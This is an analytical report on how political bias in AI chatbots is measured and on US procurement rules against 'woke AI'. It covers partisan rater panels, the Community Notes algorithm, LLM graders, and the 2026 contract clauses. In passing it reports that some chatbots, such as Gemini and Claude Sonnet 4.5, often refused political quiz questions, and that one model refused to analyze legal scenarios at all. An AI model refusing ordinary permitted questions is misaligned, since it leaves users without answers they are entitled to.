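In the 1985 Beirut experiment, ratings of bias depended greatly on who the judges were. On a scale where 5 meant fair and lower numbers meant bias against Israel, the 68 pro-Israeli students averaged 2.9, the 27 pro-Arab students 6.7, and the 49 neutral students 3.8.

| Panel | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Both partisan groups, weighted equally | 4.8 |
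| Both partisan groups, weighted by their numbers | 4.0 |
| Neutral students only | 3.8 |
| All 144 students | 3.9 |

The first panel would rate the broadcasts as almost fair, and the other panels would rate them as biased against Israel by about a point. A partisan panel that was 55% pro-Arab would rate them as exactly fair. Recruiting more students of each kind would make each panel's average more precise, but the averages would still differ.

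Weighting the two sides equally works only if their errors cancel out, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they did. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove particular errors from the ratings, or to define neutrality so that the judges' disagreement becomes part of the measurement.

### Hiding the source and comparing answers

The simplest way to make judgments of bias more reliable is to hide the source of the text, as the 2025 survey of 24 models did. This keeps knowledge of the source from affecting readers' ratings, but their own commitments still affect them.

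Hiding the source can also discard useful evidence. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) argues that ignoring the source is a substantive policy, not a neutral default. When people can't check a claim, it matters who makes it and what they stand to lose by making it. For example, a conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax gives a reader different evidence from an environmental group that makes the same argument. Loi accepts hiding the source when judges can inspect the claim directly. A panel judging whether an answer treats both sides fairly can inspect the answer itself, so it doesn't need the developer's name, but a user who can't check an answer about Taiwan may well need the name to decide whether to believe it.

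Paired comparison, which the 2025 survey also used, cancels out a reader's error when the error affects both answers equally. It works less well when the size of the error depends on the text, as it did in the 2021 experiment with headlines about Trump. When the byline named an algorithm, Trump's opponents rated the pro-Trump and anti-Trump headlines 3.5 points apart on average, and his supporters rated them 3.8 points apart. When the byline named a reporter, the figures were 3.4 and 4.1. The two groups' figures were fairly close, but the comparison did not remove the effect of partisanship. Comparisons alone also cannot establish which answer is neutral.

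### Balanced panels and equal approval

Another remedy is to recruit equal numbers of raters from each party. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which small, politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the accuracy of headlines. Their ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true or false. This match with an outside standard is evidence that the ratings were valid, but fairness has no equally accepted standard to compare a panel with.

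Party is also a poor guide to people's views on some issues. In their study of balanced chatbot answers, Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main divide between liberals and conservatives. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could therefore be mostly for or mostly against the death penalty. The researchers avoided this by grouping people by their position on each issue.

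They also used a definition of neutrality that doesn't require anyone to locate the center. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, had proposed it a year earlier in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025). People on each side say whether an answer fairly includes their view among others. Of the answers that both sides approve at the same rate, the neutral one is the one with the highest approval, which Stray calls maximum equal approval. He modeled this on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which opponents should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

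Stray and colleagues made the definition precise in two steps. First, they discard any answer if another one has more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the answer with the smallest gap:

**neutral answer = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|**

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the two sides' approval scores. The study's average scores illustrate why both steps are necessary. The two sides approved of Grok's default answers almost equally, but both scored GPT's balanced answers higher. GPT's conservative answers stay on the frontier because conservatives scored them highest, but the gap between the two sides' scores is large.

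The balanced answer was the neutral one on 60% of the 20 issues, and the next most successful type was neutral on 15%. Every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. Stray was less hopeful in 2025, suggesting that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side. The two figures aren't directly comparable because 0.60 is an average score, not the share of people who approve.

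Ratings from both sides are necessary because participants apparently did not see one-sidedness in their own favor as much of a fault. When asked how far they agreed that an answer was fair, they scored balanced answers at most 2% lower than answers that argued only their own side. Someone who surveyed only conservatives could therefore mistake a conservative essay for a fair summary, but liberals' low ratings would reveal the problem.

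Ratings of approval, fairness and bias also correlated strongly. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that all three reflect a single attitude, which they describe as ideologically motivated approval. If so, asking people whether an answer is biased adds little to asking whether they approve of it. Equal approval from both sides is then a good measure of whether both accept an answer, but a weaker measure of whether it is biased in any other sense.

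Both sides could approve of an answer that repeats a mistake they share or leaves out a fact that embarrasses them both. Stray and colleagues expect the method to favor accuracy because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They did not test this, and they chose questions about values over purely factual ones.

Someone must also decide which positions count as sides. The researchers suggest a rule based on each group's share of the population. For example, if an answer has room for four positions, it should represent the view of any cohesive group that makes up a quarter of the population. This keeps the developer's opinion of a view out of the decision, but an answer can stop being neutral because public opinion has changed.

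### Discounting predictable approval

X, formerly Twitter, uses ratings from people who disagree to decide which corrections to show under misleading posts. In its Community Notes program, originally called Birdwatch, users write notes and other users rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm gives a note credit only for approval that the raters' viewpoints don't explain. Wojcik and colleagues, who developed it at Twitter, predict each rating as:

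**predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ**

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *iᵤ* is how lenient the particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *fᵤ* and the note's is *fₙ*, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, *iₙ*, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the others. The algorithm infers viewpoints from the ratings, without data on which party a rater supports, and gives similar values to people who tend to judge the same notes alike.

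Suppose *μ* is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and left-wing and right-wing raters have viewpoints of −1 and +1.

| | Partisan note (*iₙ* = 0, *fₙ* = −0.4) | Broadly helpful note (*iₙ* = 0.4, *fₙ* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating from the left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Predicted rating from the right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average if 80% of raters are on the left | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Credit for helpfulness (*iₙ*) | 0 | 0.4 |

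The partisan note would get quite a high simple average because most of the raters lean left, but the algorithm gives it no credit because viewpoint explains all of its support. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, a note that divides raters by viewpoint gets a large *fₙ* and a small *iₙ*, while a note that people of different viewpoints approve gets the reverse. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule for the company's program, in which people who have disagreed about earlier notes must agree that a new one is helpful.

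Wojcik and colleagues compared their algorithm with an earlier rule that required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". The algorithm was better at selecting notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful. Randomly chosen survey participants who were shown notes also became less likely to agree with the misleading claims the notes addressed, which is evidence that the selected notes were informative as well as popular.

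Researchers could use the same equation to measure bias in chatbots by asking people whether an answer is fair instead of whether a note is helpful. They would need many people to rate each answer, so the method suits a fixed set of test answers better than everyday conversations, which usually have one reader.

But the equation has only one dimension of viewpoint, and people disagree along more than one. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings from X and found that adding a second dimension, which they interpret as trust in institutions, improved its predictions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

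X may have been right to reject some of these notes. They got low scores for helpfulness even when the model had two dimensions, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them. But the finding also matters for chatbots, because two conservatives who differ in how much they trust public health agencies may disagree about an answer on vaccines, and a model with only a left–right dimension could wrongly score the answer as low quality because of that disagreement.

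The algorithm may also be open to manipulation. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could change which notes appeared, and another study arguing that the system pressures minority raters to follow the majority. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives all raters equal influence, however careful or careless they are.

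### Training readers to notice slanted words

Researchers can try to make people better judges of bias instead of correcting their ratings afterward. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) tested six kinds of label on 214 Americans. Participants first read nine short news statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Some saw the biased words highlighted, and others saw a gauge showing whether the share of biased words was low, medium or high. The other labels included a plain bar and a trust score, and a control group saw no labels. Everyone then read six statements about abortion without labels and clicked on the words they thought were biased.

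| | No label | Highlights | Gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased words that participants found | 25% | 37% | 38% |
| Marked words that were biased | 77% | 82% | 76% |

The highlights and the gauge both improved a score that combines these two percentages. Only the highlights improved a second measure, which tests how well people tell biased words from unbiased ones, so the gauge may just have encouraged people to mark more words. None of the other four labels reliably improved detection. The plain bar made statements seem less biased, perhaps because readers took a bar 30% to 50% full to mean there was little bias.

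People were worse at detecting bias in statements that matched their politics. The second measure showed this for both liberals and conservatives, but the combined score showed a clear drop only for liberals. The labels did not remove this effect. Relative to the pattern among moderates, liberals rated statements from their own side as more biased overall, although they were worse at finding the biased words in them. People can apparently suspect that a text is slanted without being able to identify the slanted parts.

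The correct answers are also somewhat uncertain. Three researchers experienced in this work marked the biased words, and their agreement was only 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The two most experienced reached 0.61. All three independently marked the same 119 words, and they had to discuss another 97 that only two of them had marked. Some of the participants' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the researchers.

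### Automated tests

AI companies mostly use models instead of people to grade political answers, because a model can grade thousands of them cheaply. In Anthropic's 2025 test, a second model compares the answers to each pair of matching requests, so nobody has to define a neutral answer. It judges whether the two are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

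OpenAI's 2025 test instead scores each answer separately. It uses about 500 prompts, ranging from neutral to politically charged, on 100 topics. The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's charged language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Including charged prompts makes sense, since Stray and colleagues found that people approved significantly less of answers to charged questions than of answers to neutral ones. But without a matching answer to compare, the score depends more on the grader's standard for a good answer.

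Stray and colleagues criticize the companies' tests for giving too little detail about their methods, considering only the American left–right divide, omitting human ratings, and not defining words such as "balance" rigorously. The first criticism is less fair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. Anthropic also reported that human graders agreed with each other on 85% of even-handedness ratings, while its own grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on 92%. The models' agreement is evidence that they grade consistently, but models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes.

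This problem affects researchers as well as companies. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) note in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* that researchers who use models to judge ideology often don't check whether the models' judgments match people's or one another's. They also share the earlier objection that forcing a model to choose an answer can hide its tendency to avoid political questions, although their experiments used only GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model.

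### Testing the graders

*Poli-Bias* tested seven models by swapping the countries in legal scenarios, and checked its AI graders against human ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each pair of answers from 0 to 3 on five kinds of inconsistency, such as loaded language and uneven use of legal standards, for a total of up to 15. The Chinese model GLM-4.7 scored the same pairs, and two people independently scored 50 of them without seeing the models' grades.

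| Weighted kappa | All 50 pairs | Randomly chosen half |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude and the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM and the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The models look worse across all 50 pairs than they would on a typical sample, because the researchers chose half of the pairs for maximal disagreement. On the random half, both models came much closer to the people. But that half contains only 25 pairs, and two people who agree may share a bias.

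The two graders, Claude and GLM, agreed more on how the models ranked than on how biased each one was. GLM's average scores were between 1.52 and 2.17 points higher than Claude's. Claude's scores for the seven models ranged from 2.87 to 4.96, so switching graders could change a model's score by about as much as the gap between the best and worst models. Yet the two graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. A buyer could use either grader to choose between models, but if a regulator banned any model scoring above 4, which models were banned would depend heavily on the grader.

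Even a low score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a tester could mistake a model's ordinary inconsistency for political bias. When the researchers kept the countries the same and reworded only the prompt's opening sentence, the graders still found substantial differences between the answers. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to this baseline for countries in tension or conflict, and 0.57 points for fictional or uncontested ones.

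Graders can also misplace the political center. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked 26 models to label about 1,000 news articles on a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points too far left, and they often labeled neutral articles left-leaning. They correctly identified 19% of far-left articles but only 2% of far-right ones. If such a model graded chatbot answers one at a time, it might report a left slant in a neutral answer. A developer who corrected for that slant would push the chatbot to the right.

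However, the labels treated as correct were based on ratings of whole news outlets. A centrist newspaper can publish a left-leaning article, and a model that labeled it left-leaning would be marked wrong. Sakhawat and colleagues also found that a model's economic views did not predict its errors on economic news, and they conclude that a model's politics are unrelated to its performance as a grader. But nearly all their models had similar politics, so a relationship would be hard to detect.

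Like people, models sometimes judge a statement by its supposed author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on political and social topics. When the models had no information about the author, average agreement was mostly above 90%. All four agreed less when told that the author was "a person from China". Agreement fell most in DeepSeek's model, by about 6% overall and 24% on international politics.

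Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but one of their examples suggests another explanation. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was given as "a person" and 0% when the author was given as "a person from China". DeepSeek explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Loi therefore thinks the model was reacting to a mismatch between the author and the opinion. This would also help explain why DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about Gaza when the author was supposedly Chinese, which a general prejudice against Chinese authors would not predict.

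Loi tested the idea in a later experiment with six AI systems, and the clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It rated an argument based on national security at 0.36 when the supposed author was CODEPINK, a left-wing antiwar group, and at 0.64 when the author was College Republicans. For an argument based on civil rights, the ratings were 0.74 and 0.72, respectively. A simple preference for Republicans would have raised the College Republicans' ratings on both arguments by about the same amount. Loi suggests that the model confused whether a group would really make an argument with whether the argument was good. The effect was small in two of the systems, and the experiment did not separate the effect of an unexpected opinion from other possible causes, such as the group's credibility.

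The practical remedy for a grader is to remove names that aren't relevant to the task. *Poli-Bias* hid the countries' names from both graders, and Claude's scores barely changed. Comparing two legal analyses may leave less room for assumptions about the author than deciding whether to agree with a statement about Taiwan. A grader that passes one of these checks may not pass the other.

### Whether neutrality can be measured at all

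Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible in theory and often impossible to evaluate, an objection that better graders would not answer. Staying out of a dispute can help one side, as when a chatbot refuses to say who won an election and so helps whoever disputes the result. On this view, any standard for judging neutrality is also a political choice, and making the judges agree only hides that choice.

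Fisher and colleagues still look for ways to approximate neutrality, borrowing from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that it can be a matter of degree. One way is to measure narrower properties. Testers can count how often a model refuses one side's request but grants the other's, check whether its factual claims are correct, or ask supporters of a policy whether it described their case fairly. A progressive and a conservative who disagree about what neutrality requires can still accept the same count of refusals.

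In *Poli-Bias*, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B rejected a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs involving tension or conflict. Five of the other six models did so in at most 2.8% of them. People can verify a difference like this by reading the answers, without deciding which country was right in the dispute.

A low bias score on a narrow measure does not prove that a model is neutral. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the lowest score in the study partly because it often refused to analyze either version of a scenario, and so treated the two countries alike.

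Someone must also decide which requests match. In the legal scenarios, the researchers changed only the countries' names, but they acknowledge that real countries have histories that may be relevant to a model's answer. Matching requests is harder in domestic politics, because opposing requests usually differ in more than a name, and the evidence may favor one of them. A company and its critics could agree on how often the model refused each request and still disagree about whether it should have treated them alike.

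## Whether polarized perception distorts public oversight

Officials act on complaints about biased chatbots before researchers have agreed on how to measure bias. In July 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots put Donald Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might be misleading consumers. He started this state inquiry over answers to one ranking question, which are very little evidence of a model's slant.

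Critics of such inquiries fear that oversight follows partisan perception more than the models' behavior. Their argument has three premises:

1. People's complaints of bias depend on their political commitments as well as on what a model does.
2. Officials respond mainly to complaints from their own side.
3. The response shifts scrutiny between companies, or changes models, for reasons unrelated to measured slant.

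If all three are true, a company could lose a contract because of who is in power, while a company friendlier to those in power keeps its contract even though its model is more slanted.

### Where complaints come from

The best evidence for the first premise concerns news and social media, not chatbots. *Elite Cues and Media Bias in Presidential Campaigns* (Watts, Domke and colleagues, 1999) covers the American elections of 1988, 1992 and 1996. Over that period, more people believed that the media had a liberal bias, but the balance of favorable and unfavorable coverage of the candidates did not explain the rise. News about media bias had become more common, and most of the accusations in it came from prominent conservatives.

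This finding also complicates the second premise, that voters complain first and officials then respond. Politicians who tell supporters that chatbots are "woke" may later receive complaints they helped create. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment makes this plausible for AI, since a short accusation made ChatGPT less persuasive. But three elections is a small sample, and politicians may have been repeating what their voters already thought.

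Partisans can also disagree about fair treatment even when they agree about the facts. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed Americans false headlines and asked whether social media companies should remove them. Among people who accepted that a headline was false, Republicans were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. Two chatbot users could likewise agree that a claim is false and still disagree about whether the chatbot should refuse to write an essay defending it.

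Some complaints of bias are accurate about outcomes but wrong about the cause. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 Twitter users who were politically active during the 2020 election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump group had also posted far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans judged the sites' quality. A politically neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have suspended more pro-Trump users than pro-Biden users.

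The same reasoning can defend a regulator. Suppose 40 of 50 models lean noticeably left, five lean right, and a regulator penalizes every model that leans. Left-leaning models will receive eight times as many penalties as right-leaning ones, although the rule treats both kinds alike. Most tests find that models lean left, so to show distortion, a critic has to find equally slanted models that officials treated differently.

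There is less direct evidence that officials respond mainly to their own side. Bailey was defending a president of the same party. When Trump signed an order against "woke" AI, he said that the American people did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in the models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Members of both parties see a left lean in most models, but that description of it is a Republican one. On the other hand, when Ro Khanna, a Democrat, raised the missing government tests of Chinese propaganda in his letter, he was addressing a worry that many Republicans share. These few cases can't establish how officials usually behave.

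### What the federal order demands

Trump's order is a better test of the third premise, because it has changed what companies must do to sell to the government. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars them from manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

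The order's general wording would apply to a conservative model as much as to a progressive one, but it names no right-wing doctrine. Its account of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and its evidence is three incidents of left-leaning behavior, with no measurements.

The order bans only partisan judgments that developers build in "intentionally," so it also differs from a test of measured slant in this respect. The ban would not clearly apply to a model that picked up a strong lean from its training text, but a developer who deliberately added a mild lean would break the rule unless they disclosed it. The order tells officials to let vendors comply by publishing documents such as the system prompt, so a chatbot with openly conservative instructions might pass.

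In December 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, explained how agencies should apply the order. Its memo, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets a minimum for every purchase and lists further information that an agency may request if it thinks the planned use calls for it. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstates these requirements when it describes the guidance as directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

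| | Minimum for every purchase | Optional extra information |
|---|---|---|
| General documents | Use policy, model or system card, user guides | System prompts, content filters, details of training |
| Complaints | A way for users to report answers that break the principles | – |
| Bias tests | – | The vendor's results and methods |
| Foreign connections | – | Training done abroad, changes made to satisfy other governments |

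Agencies must therefore collect complaints of bias in every case, but they do not have to ask for a test of it. A model card may include some test results, but the memo does not require any on politics. Oversight is more exposed to partisan perception than the newspaper's description suggests, because an agency could receive a hundred complaints about a model and have no measurement to compare them with.

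Critics disagree about whether the policy does too little or too much. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, notes that the guidance does not ban any particular model. A critique in Lawfare objects that vendors are allowed to evaluate themselves and that companies with existing contracts mostly escape the new requirements. But the Brennan Center (2025) predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Both criticisms can be right, because a vague rule that requires little measurement may miss real slant while still encouraging companies to guess what officials dislike.

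### How agencies wrote it into contracts

During 2026, agencies turned the order into contract terms but defined neutrality differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, published a draft in March. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would let the government test a model at any time for "unsolicited ideological content", using its own benchmarks and without having to reveal the data or methods, so a company could fail without learning what the test had measured. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that industry criticized an early version for lacking objective standards on bias.

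GSA's June revision dropped the reference to DEI (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026) but still banned favoring "ideological dogmas". Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of that draft too. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the industry's main complaints.

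The version that took effect in October is milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of the principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. But GSA kept the right to test for ideological content and gained more freedom to act on the results. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the company fixed the problem, whereas the October clause allows suspension at any time, with no such limit.

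Lawyers and advocates who had criticized the drafts were mostly relieved. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman says the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they consider ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves officials a little room to pressure a vendor, but much less than before.

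The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines neutrality as not systematically favoring or disfavoring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Contractors must test for neutrality, using matching prompts from opposing sides where feasible, and must fix material bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system. The clause excludes the contracts under which outside organizations run the department's laboratories.

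The Energy Department's definition is close to how researchers measure slant, and a conservative lean would violate it as clearly as a progressive one. Its weakness is the word "viewpoint", because the same clause requires accuracy, and an accurate answer about climate change disfavors one viewpoint. The department will have to decide which disputes count as factual.

The Pentagon issued its own templates on October 20. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the language to its purchase. The same model could therefore meet the Energy Department's standard, fail a GSA test, and face a third standard from the Army.

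The 2026 record only partly supports the third premise. The wording became less partisan after companies, lawyers and civil liberties groups commented on it, which is how public consultation should work. Officials have wide discretion, which they could use to punish a company for its politics. But these documents don't identify any model that has failed, so they can't show whether officials have treated equally slanted models differently.

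### The dispute with Anthropic

The administration did exclude one American developer in 2026, but the dispute was about how the government could use its model. According to The Washington Times (2026), Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". GSA ended its contract the same day, according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*.

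Courts have disagreed about the government's motive. In March, a federal judge in California blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism. The judge cited Trump's remark and an internal memo, which said the company's risk had grown because it was acting in a hostile way "through the press" (Defense One, 2026). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August the California court called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

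The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a different view in September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 supply-chain law. According to the opinion, the exclusion stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual limits on Claude's use. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) describes the ruling as one about contract terms, not speech.

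On either account, the government excluded Claude for reasons other than a test showing that its answers were slanted, so the case is poor evidence of how officials respond to slant. It is better evidence that politicians call companies "woke" for reasons other than slanted answers, so a voter who hears the word learns little about what a company's chatbot will say.

### Whether chatbots moved with Washington

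If political pressure were changing models, their answers should have shifted rightward after Trump returned to office. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of this on seven chatbots. The researchers gave each one the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question political quiz from Pew Research Center. They asked every question three times in fresh conversations, used the most common answer, and compared the results with those of a 2024 study that used the same prompts.

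Only Grok had clearly moved right, and only on the Political Compass Test. On Pew's quiz, it still came out as an "establishment liberal". The other mainstream chatbots stayed on the left when they answered. Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much more often than its predecessor.

Grok's shift seems to have come from its owner, Elon Musk. In July 2025, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the version released the next day gave low birth rates as the biggest threat instead. This fits part of the distortion argument well, because a complaint about one answer led to a change in the model without anyone measuring its slant. But Musk didn't need a government order to make the change, and he had fallen out with the president by then.

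Brookings also tested two chatbots from conservative companies. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to nearly everything, but its answers to 42.5% of the questions were inconsistent. Truth Search, from Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but still scored on the left in both quizzes. Replacing a chatbot's sources may satisfy people who complain about them without changing its answers much.

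These results can't show how companies responded to the purchasing rules. The newest Claude model in the test came out in September 2025, before OMB told agencies what to put in contracts. Later tests have used different questions, though the Washington Post still found a left lean in most models in June 2026. Refusals are also hard to interpret. A developer might train a model to avoid political questions because of pressure from the federal government, because researchers recommended it, or because a chatbot's opinions annoy customers of both parties.

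From 1949 until 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall notes that many people believe it led stations to avoid controversy altogether. An AI company that fears losing federal contracts under a neutrality rule could make its models avoid controversy too, and they would then appear less biased in a simple count of left-wing and right-wing answers.

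### Confidence in the government as regulator

A regulator's findings about bias will settle few disputes if people believe them only when their own party is in office. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and compared their answers with those from 2024. The full figures appear in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, which counts independents with the party they lean toward.

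| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively: Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively: Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly: Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly: Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The party that lacked the presidency was more skeptical of the government both times. A simple calculation separates this effect from a general loss of confidence. Suppose distrust rose by *g* points among everyone, and having the other party in power adds *p* points. Republicans gained the presidency and Democrats lost it, so:

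**Republicans: g − p = −9**

**Democrats: g + p = +20**

This gives a general rise of 5.5 points and a party effect of 14.5. The general rise is close to the five-point increase Pew found among all adults, from 62% to 67%. By this estimate, which party held power mattered nearly three times as much as whatever made Americans more skeptical overall.

The calculation assumes that the party effect is equally large for both sides, and it can't show why confidence changed. The Trump administration also reversed earlier federal oversight of AI, which would give a Democrat who wants strict rules good reason to lose confidence, whoever was president. Researchers could separate party loyalty from policy only if a president regulated AI the way the other party wanted.

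Views of companies have also polarized, even though elections don't change who runs them. In the Axios Harris Poll of company reputations, as reported by The Washington Times, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which was fighting the administration in court, had a gap of only one point in 2026. Perhaps Democrats now judge AI companies partly by how friendly they seem to the president. But Anthropic first appeared in the poll in 2026, so its gap may always have been small.

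Pew's figures suggest that few Democrats today would trust a certificate of neutrality from the executive branch, and perhaps few Republicans would under the next Democratic president. Republicans might not trust one now either, since 61% of them have little or no confidence in the government, which their party runs.

### Restrictions on foreign models

Restrictions on foreign models raise a similar problem, because officials have mixed concerns about slant with concerns about security. GSA's March draft allowed contractors to use only American AI. It would have excluded French models as well as Chinese ones, although audits have found state censorship in Chinese models and nothing comparable in those of the French company Mistral. The June draft dropped the nationality requirement. It instead requires that no foreign government control the model or be able to compel disclosure of government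 data, and that no adversary government develop or operate it. These conditions are much closer to the reasons a developer's identity can be evidence of bias.

The two concerns still appear together in the rules. OMB's memo is about ideological bias, but its optional questions cover training abroad and changes made to satisfy any government other than the US federal government, which, read literally, includes California and the European Union as well as China. GSA also asked for comments on whether its clause dealt with foreign owners who might covertly change a model in ways that affect data, outputs or decisions, a question that covers both stolen data and slanted answers.

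Officials can justify restricting a model because it is slanted or because it exposes data, but these are separate problems and need separate evidence. Officials who cite security when their real concern is bias can exclude a model without testing it. If they are worried about security but cite bias, a good result on a bias test might reassure them even though the model still exposes data.

The October clause makes some allowance for outside inspection. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors do not have to pass the requirements on origin and foreign control down to subcontractors for "fully open" models, whose code and training data anyone can examine. Models released with only their weights do not qualify, which excludes many downloadable Chinese models even though researchers can test them. Published training data would, however,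 make it easier to find out why a model avoids a subject.

### When a partisan complaint is right

Some political complaints about AI come from one side and are still correct, though the distortion argument can make every complaint look like a symptom of partisanship. The order's best-known example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and the Pope. Brookings identifies it as Google's Gemini and says conservatives led the backlash, but people of any political view can check such images against history. In another of the order's examples, a model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A skeptical progressive could repeat that test of equal treatment.

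People who complain of bias may also notice faults that automated tests miss. Hall reports that AI models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. If a regulator relied only on automated grading, a company could pass even if most of its users in both parties saw a slant.

Hall also makes a democratic argument for using public perception. Since no test can settle questions of value, someone has to choose a fair default, and Hall would rather base that choice on Americans' judgments than leave it to the government or a few executives. When Democrats and Republicans agree that an answer leans left, a developer has a good reason to change it, and an official who asks for the change is not merely serving one party.

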